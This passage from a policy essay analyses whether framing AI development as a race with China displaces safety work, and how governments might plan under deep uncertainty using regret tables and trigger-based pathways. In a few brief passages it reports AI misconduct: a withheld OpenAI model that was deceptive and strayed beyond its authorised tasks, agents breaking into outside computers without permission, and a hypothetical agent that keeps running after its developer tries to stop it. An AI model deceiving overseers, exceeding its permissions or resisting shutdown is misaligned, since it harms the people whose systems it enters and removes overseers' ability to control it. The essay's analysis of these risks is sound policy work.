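With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If *e* falls to 0.5, each team chooses complete safety, and the chance of disaster is zero.

This comparison nearly isolates the effect of framing, because it changes only the teams' hostility, *e*, and keeps their number and abilities the same. Someone who agrees with Marc Andreessen that Chinese dominance is the greatest risk from AI has an *e* of about 1 or more. A strategy document that spreads this view among the people who set safety levels would lead them to take fewer precautions.

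The model does not estimate how much a document can raise *e*, though, and the head of a laboratory may already hate the thought of losing to a company in the same city. It also assumes a race with one winner, so it cannot show whether framing would start such a race.

### Whether it is safer not to know

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with *µ* = 1:

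| What each team knows | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the fewest precautions, since they have little chance of winning otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster, while a leader that is 0.6 ahead has a 40 per cent chance. This supports Anthropic's argument that a longer lead gives a country time to be careful, at least when the leader knows how far ahead it is.

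In this model, the danger is always lowest when nobody knows anything. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to that situation, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Many AI strategists say much the same today. If they are right, their uncertainty is a reason not to hurry, because they have less reason to cut corners than people who know where they stand. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the related argument that certainty about what it takes to build superintelligence might encourage a confident leader to race, while uncertainty leaves neither side sure of winning.

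The finding also seems to count against gathering intelligence on rivals, which both the White House plan and Stokes recommend. Later research suggests that this depends on how much luck affects who wins. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let a weaker country win by luck. In their model, countries that learn about each other may compete less if they find that they are far apart, or drastically reduce safety if they find that they are close. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead makes victory nearly certain. When nobody knows how research effort leads to success, a small lead probably guarantees much less, so openness is more likely to help.

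Ignorance about a rival can also start a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that American uncertainty about Germany's progress helped drive the Manhattan Project. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) identifies a similar problem with AI models that companies use internally before releasing them. The longer a company can keep a model hidden, the bigger the lead it can build before rivals respond, and the more tempting it is to break an agreement to slow down.

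Safety work can reveal progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that publishes verified evidence of a dangerous capability. Outsiders can then fix the weaknesses the AI could exploit, but a rival may also infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up. Laboratories with valuable leads therefore stay silent more often. Rewarding warnings produces more of them, but can also make rivals more likely to speed up after each one. With one set of invented values in Ding's formulas, a 50 per cent larger reward produces 50 per cent more warnings, but also raises the chance that the rival speeds up after each one from 50 to 75 per cent.

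Ding still finds that a laboratory's warnings make an accident less likely overall if it issues them only to prevent an accident that would hurt everyone. A government that wants to keep rivals from speeding up can also offer a confidential channel for some warnings. In the model, competition gives this kind of safety work more drawbacks but doesn't make it pointless.

### A race in the laboratory

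Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people in a game where each repeatedly chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate reward. Unsafe choices also raised that player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

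The main predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 per cent, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict what they did. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Players who fell behind also tended to choose Unsafe more, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

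The experiment needs replication because the researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions failed. Everyone also played the same race, so the results show how people respond to competition rather than to descriptions of it. If people copy a rival's recklessness, a document that describes the rival as reckless might have the same effect, even if the description is wrong. Researchers could test this by changing only how they describe the opponent.

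### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

In 2025 the British and American governments removed the word "safety" from the names of their bodies that test advanced AI. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. By October 2026 the American body had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

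| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Work that stayed | Testing for cyber, chemical and biological dangers | Testing for cyber, chemical and biological dangers |
| Work that left | Bias and freedom of speech | None named in the announcement |
| New work | Crime, including fraud and child sexual abuse | Opposing foreign regulation of American technology |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Departures, and no permanent head in late 2026 |
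| Money | £66 million in 2025–26, then a planned £60 million a year | $10 million a year from Congress, with $27 million requested for 2027 |

The British change looks more like a narrower remit than a retreat from safety. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promising that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that other parts of his department would handle bias. He added that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this. The institute was still working on the problem in November 2026, when its leaders warned Burnham about it.

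The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported critics' fears of a shift from safety to national security. People who regard bias as a safety problem can fairly say that the institute stopped doing some safety work, even if another team took it over.

Race framing was present but not prominent. In a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), DSIT called on democracies to "maintain our leadership in AI". Most of the press release was about crime, security and economic growth. The renaming also came within weeks of DeepSeek's release of R1, so it is hard to separate the change in language from a change in the rivalry.

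The American announcement was more hostile to regulation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). NIST (2025), the parent agency, described the centre as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research.

By late 2026, the US centre for AI safety had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In April, officials had dismissed a new director within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally, which critics feared could lead the centre to soften its findings.

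Britain's institute also dropped the word "safety" from its name. It still has about eight times the American budget, although DSIT's published plan cut its yearly funding by 9 per cent after the first year. This suggests that dropping the word isn't enough to weaken an institute. American race framing may have been stronger and so had a stronger effect, but comparing two countries that differ in so many other ways can't settle the question. Rapid changes of leadership, for example, could have damaged the American centre whatever the administration thought about China.

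### Fewer rules and lower standards

The evidence is more direct when politicians give the race as their reason for limiting regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and its supporters warned that America would lose to China without it. This is fairly good evidence that race framing affects what legislators propose, though some supporters surely wanted fewer rules anyway. It is weaker evidence that race framing displaces safety work, because the ban never became law.

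Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if three things are true:

- A lead gained by dropping rules will last.
- Rules slow innovation substantially.
- Moving faster without them makes the country more secure.

He disputes all three. Against the first, he cites measurements showing that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. Against the second, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies, drawing partly on research into environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to AI. Against the third, he argues that weak rules help people who want to spread propaganda or build biological weapons, and make an uncontrollable AI more likely.

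His second argument complicates the claim that race framing displaces safety work. If good rules slow AI development only a little, then *µ* is high in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and even a team in a fierce race has little reason to drop them. Politicians who drop them anyway are misjudging regulation as well as responding to a race. Better evidence of how much rules slow development might then protect safety work even if people keep talking about China in the same way.

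Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make a related argument about safety standards, mainly for military AI. They accuse AI companies and some safety organisations of using a supposed arms race with China and speculation about human extinction to justify risks that engineers would not normally accept. They also think these groups have weakened the meaning of terms such as "safety case", which in other industries is a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

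The history of risk limits gives a reason to doubt that a race must lower standards. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed ways to set limits on risk during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. For nuclear power, he proposed a ceiling of about 100 deaths a year for every million people, roughly the everyday risk people already accept. He also thought elected governments should decide how much risk was acceptable and engineers should only measure it. The United States developed strict standards during a real arms race, so whether a race lowers standards seems to depend partly on who sets them.

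Khlaaf and Myers West show that people use the race to argue for lower standards. They do not show that standards for AI have fallen, and they note that governments have yet to agree on any. They also blame two kinds of rhetoric, which makes it hard to tell how much race framing contributes.

### What the spending figures can show

The institutes' budgets are among the few figures on safety effort that outsiders can trace. At companies, displacement would mean that a smaller share of money, staff or computing power goes to safety, or that comparable models get less testing time. Ratios of safety spending to total spending circulate widely, as do claims that testing has shrunk from months to days, but such figures are useful here only if readers can find out who measured them and how.

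Companies' figures on safety work would be hard to compare even if they were honest. One company might count training a model to refuse dangerous requests as safety work, while another counts it as ordinary product development. A company that automated its tests could also finish them faster without testing less. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is better documented than any spending ratio, but the company explained the decision by pointing to what careless competitors might do, so it is evidence about the effects of competition more than those of race framing.

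### Safety work that the race pays for

Competitive arguments can also win money for safety. The think tank IFP argues that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do all the work the White House plan assigns it, and presents the funding as a way to protect American security and keep American standards dominant. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, for work that includes testing frontier models quickly and evaluating Chinese ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told Congress in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). In June a House committee advanced a bill to give the centre a permanent basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

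Some of the testing is useful whatever the motive. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The centre developed it with Scale AI, which had used the race argument at the Pentagon. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered questions even when they identified them as potentially dangerous.

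Britain has also mixed the two motives. In October 2026 the government gave the AI Security Institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the money was part of a package that would also help British AI companies grow. Ministers argued that the country would get the economic benefits of AI only if it could withstand the dangers.

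The American government has also gained earlier access to new models. The voluntary framework that Trump ordered in June 2026 was meant to let officials examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare reported in October that Washington's order to Anthropic that month had made the company withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and that OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its analysis called the result a licensing system in practice.

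An administration that talked constantly about winning was therefore willing to delay American models. That is good evidence against the claim that race framing always pushes safety aside. It is not evidence that the framing helped, because the jump in AI's hacking ability that spring would have alarmed almost any government. Because the framework is secret, outsiders also can't tell whether officials use the 30 days to look for signs that a model might escape control, or mostly to look for ways that foreigners could misuse it.

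Competitive reasons for safety support testing a Chinese model for hidden flaws or protecting an American one from thieves. They are much less help to an official who finds that the leading American model is too dangerous to release and that a Chinese one is close behind.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI faced a decision of that kind in September 2026. Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive than OpenAI wanted and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

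OpenAI gave up a release while it was competing hard with Anthropic, Google and Chinese developers, which would not be expected if competition always overrode safety. The sacrifice was limited, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. After its agents' earlier break-ins, the company may also have feared that a badly behaved model could harm its customers and reputation. Even so, it tested the model against its standard and acted on the result.

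The decision is weaker evidence about framing. By then OpenAI had also moved from warning about China to asking for mandatory rules, so its language and behaviour became more cautious at about the same time, after the same incidents. Less race talk went with more safety work, which believers in displacement could count as support, but the incidents probably caused both, just as a rival's breakthrough could cause both a speech about the race and a cut in testing.

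### Which safety work is most at risk

The evidence fits a change in the kind of safety work better than a general decline. Governments that talk about competition have kept testing AI models for risks from cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, because these dangers also matter to the people who plan for conflict with rivals. They have given less protection to work on bias, binding rules and public reporting. Race framing probably contributed most to the attempts to block state AI laws, since politicians gave it as their reason, but Congress did not pass the ban.

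Research on controlling AI is the most important area where displacement is uncertain. It doesn't counter a foreign rival, so competitive arguments give officials little reason to fund it, yet it would matter most in the futures where racing does the greatest harm. Britain's institute has continued this research under its new name, and the White House plan also called for some of it. Displacement would be much easier to detect if governments published their annual spending on this research separately from other security testing.

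## What a strategy consistent with deep uncertainty would contain

Governments that don't know whether there is an AI race, or whether anyone could control what wins it, still have to decide what to fund and what to forbid. People who plan water supplies, coastal defences and climate policy have worked on similar problems since the 1990s, and two of their methods suit AI strategy. In robust decision making, planners test plans against many possible futures and look for a plan that does acceptably well in most of them. In adaptive pathways, they take later steps when certain events happen instead of on set dates.

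### Robust decision making

Most policy analysis starts with a forecast, so people have to agree about the future before they can agree on a plan. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that relying on predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions when uncertainty is deep. Robust decision making starts with the plan instead, so people who expect different futures may still agree on where it would fail and how to repair it.

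RAND analysts went through these steps in an early study of climate policy:

1. They framed the decision. A government could tax carbon, subsidise clean technology, do both or do neither, and the analysts would judge it by economic output and emissions.
2. They ran each policy through many futures. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how quickly new technologies would become cheaper. They generated 1,611 combinations that all reproduced the previous 50 years but led to very different emissions by mid-century.
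3. They looked for the futures in which each policy failed. A tax alone did best if climate damage was small and new technologies spread easily. The tax and subsidy together did better elsewhere, and lost little even where the tax alone won.
4. They revised and tested again. They dropped the two weakest policies, compared the others more closely, and had a computer search for a future that would overturn their conclusion. It found none.
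5. They set signposts. The tax would return to its starting level if economic growth fell below a set rate, and the subsidy would end once the technology's market share showed that it had caught on or failed.

*Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction for policy researchers, divides the framing step into uncertainties, policy levers, relationships and measures of success. For an AI strategy, the uncertainties would include the rival's aims, how long a lead lasts and how hard AI is to control. The levers would include spending, testing rules and export controls. The relationships are the hardest part, since nobody has a tested model of, for example, how export controls affect a rival's willingness to negotiate. The guide advises analysts to keep separate scores for goals such as safety, welfare and freedom, because a single total hides the trade-offs between them.

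Few people have used these methods on AI. CFG's scoring exercise resembled them but was simpler. A paper from April 2026 took a similar approach to AI and jobs (Carnegie Endowment). It compared "patient", "excited" and "alarmed" views of AI, identified where they disagree, and looked for indicators to track and policies that would hold up under all three. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, calls computer modelling of this kind a "blind spot" in AI governance and reports no known examples. However, *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) had already applied robust decision making to automation policy.

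### Adaptive pathways

In 2006, new national climate scenarios forced Dutch water planners to redo plans based on the old ones. They wanted to depend less on any one set of scenarios, so they began asking under what conditions each measure would stop working. One flood defence might be enough until the sea has risen one metre, and another until it has risen two. The scenarios then affect only how soon planners need the next measure.

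In an adaptive plan, the government takes one step now, makes small preparations that keep later steps possible, and takes those later steps only when a trigger occurs. This suits AI because forecasters disagree so much about dates. The dates in the *AI 2027* forecasts have changed more than once. A government that had planned to act when AI could carry out most AI research, rather than on a set date, would not have needed to change its plan each time.

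The trigger has to come early enough for the next step to take effect before the current one fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country's safeguards stop being adequate once AI agents can work alone on tasks that take people 160 hours. Stronger safeguards take 12 months to build, and the length of task agents can manage doubles every four months. That allows three doublings, so work has to begin when agents reach 20 hours. If the length doubles every three months instead, there are four doublings and the trigger falls to 10 hours. Faster progress requires an earlier trigger, unless the government has prepared well enough to build the safeguards in less than a year.

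### A worked example

A country leading in AI could race, putting speed first and dropping safeguards that get in the way. It could also slow down alone, whatever other countries do. A middle strategy would build computing capacity, skills and safety research together, test models before release, and commit the government in advance to slow or stop development under specified conditions.

The scores in this table are illustrative and run from 0 to 100. The figures in brackets show regret, the gap between a strategy's score and the best score available in that future.

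| Strategy | Plateau | Steady progress, strong rival | Rapid progress, control easy | Rapid progress, control hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 60 (10) | 80 (0) | 90 (0) | 0 (60) | 60 |
| Build capacity with safeguards and triggers | 70 (0) | 70 (10) | 70 (20) | 50 (10) | 20 |
| Slow down alone | 65 (5) | 30 (50) | 20 (70) | 60 (0) | 70 |

The middle strategy scores highest only in the plateau, but it is never more than 20 points below the best strategy. Racing scores highest in two futures but loses everything in the last. A country that slows down alone gives up 70 points if control turns out to be easy.

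Someone who is willing to give odds can compare averages. Let *p* be the chance of rapid progress with control hard, and suppose the other three futures are equally likely. Racing averages 76.7 across those three, so it has the higher expected score when

76.7 × (1 − *p*) > 70 × (1 − *p*) + 50 × *p*

Racing has the highest average score only if *p*, the probability of the last future, is below about 12 per cent. Slowing down alone has the highest average only if *p* is above about 76 per cent. An author who accepts these scores and recommends racing on that basis is claiming to be at least 88 per cent sure that the last future won't happen. That may be a reasonable judgement, but it is inconsistent with saying that nobody knows the odds.

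The scoring in this example favours racing because it gives a loss of control a score of 0. If a loss of control scored −1,000 instead, racing would have the higher average only when *p* is below about 0.6 per cent.

The scores also depend on whose interests they measure. An essay in TIME points out that an AI company's payoffs can differ from society's. Most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but investors and researchers who hope for wealth or fame might care a lot.

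### What safeguards cost

A defender of racing would dispute the middle strategy's scores. If testing and delay let a rival take the lead, that strategy might score only 20 in both of the futures where racing does best. Its scores would then be 70, 20, 20 and 50, and its largest regret would be 70. Racing would win because its largest regret is 60.

The rule for choosing matters too:

| Rule | If safeguards cost little | If safeguards cost the lead |
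|---|---|---|
| Smallest largest regret | Middle strategy (20) | Race (60) |
| Best worst case | Middle strategy (50) | Middle strategy and slowing down alone (20 each) |
| Highest average, with all four futures equally likely | Middle strategy (65) | Race (57.5) |
| Regret of 20 or less in the most futures | Middle strategy (four) | Race (three) |

The middle strategy wins by all four rules if safeguards barely reduce the lead, but racing wins by three of them if safeguards eliminate it. Two people could therefore agree about every possible future and still disagree about racing, because only one of them thinks safeguards would greatly reduce the lead. The reduction would have to be large, though, because the middle strategy keeps the smallest regret as long as it scores above 20 against a strong rival and above 30 where control is easy.

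Nobody has measured well how much delay waiting periods would cause. Lifland's estimates suggest that periods of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months, which is a small part of a two-year lead but most of a three-month one.

Some rules speed up the adoption of a technology. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) cites a US law from 2000 that made electronic signatures legally valid, and 2016 rules for small drones, after which registrations rose rapidly. But these examples concern adoption, and people who want to race worry mostly about losing the lead in development.

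A country that falls behind because of its safeguards could still overtake the winner, as Jackson describes. In his illustration, the latecomer needs only 5 per cent less damage from accidents, but catching up could take a long time. Suppose AI brings each country 100 points of benefit a year, and the latecomer starts two years after the winner. If accidents wipe out 95 of the winner's points each year, the winner gains 5 points a year and the latecomer gains 9.75, so the latecomer catches up about four years after the winner started. If accidents wipe out only 50, catching up takes about 42 years. Resilience can make up for lost speed only if AI does almost as much harm as good, or if one country is much better than the other at limiting the harm.

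### Sorting real measures

Governments don't have to choose one strategy as a package. They can sort measures by how much each depends on which future arrives.

| Group | Measures | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Useful in every future | Technical experts in government, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, research on controlling AI | They help whether AI stalls or takes off, with or without a race |
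| Hedges | Backup systems for power and communications, protection of models against theft, a modest amount of domestic computing capacity | They limit the loss if an AI system, a supplier or a rival causes trouble |
| Options to keep open | Tools for verifying a treaty, a hotline with China, legal powers to halt a release, sites and permits for data centres | They cost fairly little now and make a later step possible |
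| Steps awaiting a trigger | A compulsory pause, a crash programme of data centres, looser safeguards | They would be very costly in the wrong future |

Researchers have already listed much of the work the first group needs. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a set of international research priorities, includes assessing the risk of losing control, monitoring the AI ecosystem and responding to incidents.

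Computing capacity appears in three rows because its scale and timing determine what kind of bet it is. A government could secure land and grid connections now without deciding to build the largest possible data centres. Clifford and CFG would have done well to treat their more expensive proposals this way.

Chip export controls don't fit neatly into any group. They help most against a strong rival, but they may also make that rival less willing to negotiate. Since they are already in force, a consistent strategy would set conditions for loosening as well as tightening them. One condition for loosening might be that China accepts inspections at its largest data centres.

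### Drafting the signposts

A useful signpost specifies an event, who will confirm it and what happens next. The thresholds in these samples are guesses that a government would need to test:

| Question | Trigger | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rival racing? | Two separate intelligence assessments find that China is moving more than a third of its AI computing power into one state project | Expand secure computing capacity and propose mutual limits |
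| Does a lead last? | Followers match every leading model within six months for three years | Stop subsidising the lead and spend the money on adoption and defence |
| Can people control AI? | Outside evaluators confirm that an AI agent kept running on other people's machines after its developer tried to stop it | Halt training of more capable models until evaluators have tested a remedy |
| Has progress stalled? | Models show no clear improvement in two years on a fixed set of work tasks | Cancel data centres that builders have not started |
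| Do safeguards cost the lead? | Thorough testing puts domestic models more than six months behind foreign ones | Keep the tests for loss of control, drop the least useful ones and offer the rival matching rules |

The evaluators that Amodei wants inside AI companies could confirm some of these events. A threshold can also be too low. If a government had decided in 2024 to halt development as soon as an AI agent broke into an outside system without permission, the incidents of 2026 would have triggered the halt. Some people would think the halt was right, but the government should debate that before such an incident happens.

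Metrics also go out of date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, 2025), prepared at the governor's request, advises policymakers to be ready to replace a metric, not only adjust its threshold. For example, a threshold based on computing power would miss an equally dangerous model that used less of it.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that AI companies' safety policies have internal triggers but lack external signposts and shared plans for a crisis. It proposes a public registry in which laboratories, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans for a common set of scenarios. The authority in charge would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also put up a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger occurred.

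Mengesha explains that companies are unlikely to do this unprompted because they would bear the cost of slowing down or keeping staff on standby, while everyone would share the benefit. Precise triggers would also reduce their freedom to bargain with regulators. False alarms damage the system's credibility, and missed signals let harm build up.

### Drexler's case against betting on a race

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that uncertainty is itself a reason to cooperate. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* lists things that no government can know with confidence, including what the next AI systems will do, what a rival has secretly developed or stolen, and whether its own intelligence agencies are right. It gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside American infrastructure for years before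 its discovery in 2023. Drexler concludes that no country has good reason to be confident of winning.

He adds that gaining such confidence could be dangerous. A nuclear power that thought it was losing the race might see defeat as a threat to its existence. It might then detonate a nuclear weapon at high altitude off its rival's coast, which would destroy unprotected electronics, including data centres, hundreds of kilometres inland.

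Uncertainty about winning is a weak argument against racing by itself, since people often make good bets that they will probably lose. The danger of provoking an attack is a better argument because it reduces the value of racing in the futures where racing looks best. In the original worked example, suppose an attack would cut racing's score to 0. If racing has more than about a 22 per cent chance of provoking one, it does worse than the middle strategy in all four futures. But the middle strategy could also provoke an attack if it produced a large lead, so it would need to include some way to reassure the rival.

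Drexler proposes "structured transparency", in which each side can check limits on the other's weapons without learning how they work. He also wants countries to look for deals that benefit all of them and to use AI to build defences that threaten nobody. They could begin with joint work on verification, safety standards and defensive technology, which he calls "zero-regret options". He thinks they could keep competing for now and make a "late pivot" to cooperation as the risks become clearer.

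He doesn't specify an event that would start the pivot, and if control of AI fails first, the pivot will come too late. He is also much more confident about the long term than the short term. He expects AI to produce provably secure software first, then better verification, and only later large-scale production of defences, because each depends on the one before. That order is plausible, but a strategy that relied on it would need a plan in case the defences arrive late.

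### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, but they also advise policymakers who are unsure whether this view is right. They reject a compromise between the views of people who fear superintelligence and people who don't. Restricting powerful AI to a few developers might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power and make ordinary risks worse. Making AI widely available would spread power and reduce ordinary risks, but it could make a superintelligence harder to contain.

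They also reject probability estimates, because there are no similar past cases or precise models on which to base them. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions prove wrong. Their proposal is resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They divide it into four kinds of measures:

- protecting foundations of democracy, such as a free press
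- building capacity through research, transparency rules and technical expertise in government
- preparing specific protections, such as early warning systems and incident reporting
- spreading power through competition, openly available models and several regulators

They call the first three "no regret" policies. They admit that the last could make a superintelligence harder to control, but would still pursue that policy cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course is possible with competition policy, which a government can reverse, but not with open models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. On an adaptive pathway, the release of the most capable open models would have to wait for evidence that they were safe.

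Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, partly because an AI system would have to perform well on small tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. The incidents of 2026 weaken this argument, because OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers although nobody had trusted them with access. Narayanan and Kapoor also see no clear reason for countries to race by neglecting safety, since accidents mostly hurt the country where they happen. They compare AI to nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, never caused an arms race. The comparison works for a faulty medical system but poorly for an AI agent that spreads to computers abroad.

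Drexler expects AI to transform the world and is mainly concerned with rival governments, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change and are mainly concerned with institutions at home. They still agree on using AI for defence, making its development more transparent and cooperating internationally. Their agreement is some evidence that these measures don't depend on a particular forecast.

Deep uncertainty doesn't settle whether to race. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct. It then argues that the West must keep control of AI's direction.

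Kapoor has since objected to "extraordinary" government interventions. According to Downes, who disagrees with him, Kapoor argues that they tend to restrict people before anyone has shown harm, burden people who did not cause the harm, and bypass normal government. A sudden compulsory pause could do all three. A legislature could avoid bypassing normal government by setting the trigger for a pause in law beforehand. If the trigger were an actual incident, some harm would have occurred before the pause began.

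### When rivals respond to the plan

Robust planning grew partly out of work on floods and water shortages. Building a dike doesn't make the sea rise faster, but a rival government may well respond to a strategy. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* addresses this problem with an analogy to the board game Othello. A player who plans a whole game around the opponent's most likely moves has no plan after the first unexpected one. The better approach is to test a general rule, such as keeping as many moves available as possible, in billions of games and find out where it fails.

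This is a good but incomplete answer, because Othello has fixed rules and a clear winner. For AI, analysts would have to test each strategy against futures in which a rival copies it, ignores it, negotiates or attacks. They would also have to ask whether the strategy makes a bad future more likely, which CFG did not do. RAND's game model includes a rival's choice, but only between two speeds.

A rival can also exploit published triggers, for example by keeping a project just below the threshold. But secret triggers can undermine cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid a climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much warming would cause the disaster, even though they wanted to prevent it. His registry is a compromise in which everyone could see the scenarios but only the relevant organisations could see the detailed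 responses.

### How the choice of futures changes the answer

Whoever chooses which futures to include can influence the result. If the worked example leaves out the future in which control is hard, racing's largest regret is 10, lower than the middle strategy's 20. Clifford's plan and Anthropic's May paper both left out that future, so their support for a national bet or a lead is to be expected.

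In a discussion of *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, its author accepted that the choice of scenarios can be arbitrary, but replied that methods exist for finding relevant ones and that using them is still better than the usual approach. Planners can also invite their critics to add scenarios. Someone who fears a loss of control and someone who expects a plateau should both find their expectations in the set. The plateau still belongs there, although Amodei reported faster progress in 2026. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* describes expert findings that AI could slow, plateau or continue to improve by 2030.

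The list of strategies matters just as much. Suppose the two countries could verify an agreement to slow down together, and the agreement would score 65, 60, 50 and 90 in the four futures. In the version where adding safeguards means losing the lead, racing's largest regret rises from 60 to 90, because the agreement does much better if control is hard. The agreement's largest regret is 40. Racing also falls behind the middle strategy, whose largest regret is still 70, although neither strategy's scores have changed. Some decision theorists consider this a flaw in the regret rule. For AI strategy, it is a reason to invest in verification, since the agreement is a real option only if it can be verified.

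### Bold measures and the cost of waiting

A plan designed for every future can contain more than mild measures that nobody opposes. Sytsma tested 81 combinations of incentives and disincentives for automation across thousands of possible futures. He distinguished between improving machines at tasks they already do and automating tasks that people do. Whichever goal he used, all the best combinations included strong incentives for improving existing automation. Whether to encourage new automation as well depended mainly on how hard new tasks were to automate and how fast automation spread by itself, so both would make good signposts. However, he measured growth and inequality, and a test that included loss of control might favour different measures.

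Waiting for a trigger can be dangerous too. The law firm Wiggin, summarising the international safety report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments either act early on limited evidence and risk inhibiting innovation, or wait and intervene too late. Secrecy makes the problem worse. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* warns that if rivals hide their progress, a signpost may become visible only when it is already time to act.

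Governments can reduce the delay by preparing expensive steps in advance. Grid connections and chip factories take years, so a government that waited for proof of a race before applying for the first permit might well be too late. A pause also needs preparation, because inspectors need training and legal authority before they can enforce it. Preparing for both a race and a pause would cost money that a government might never get back, but far less than committing to either now.
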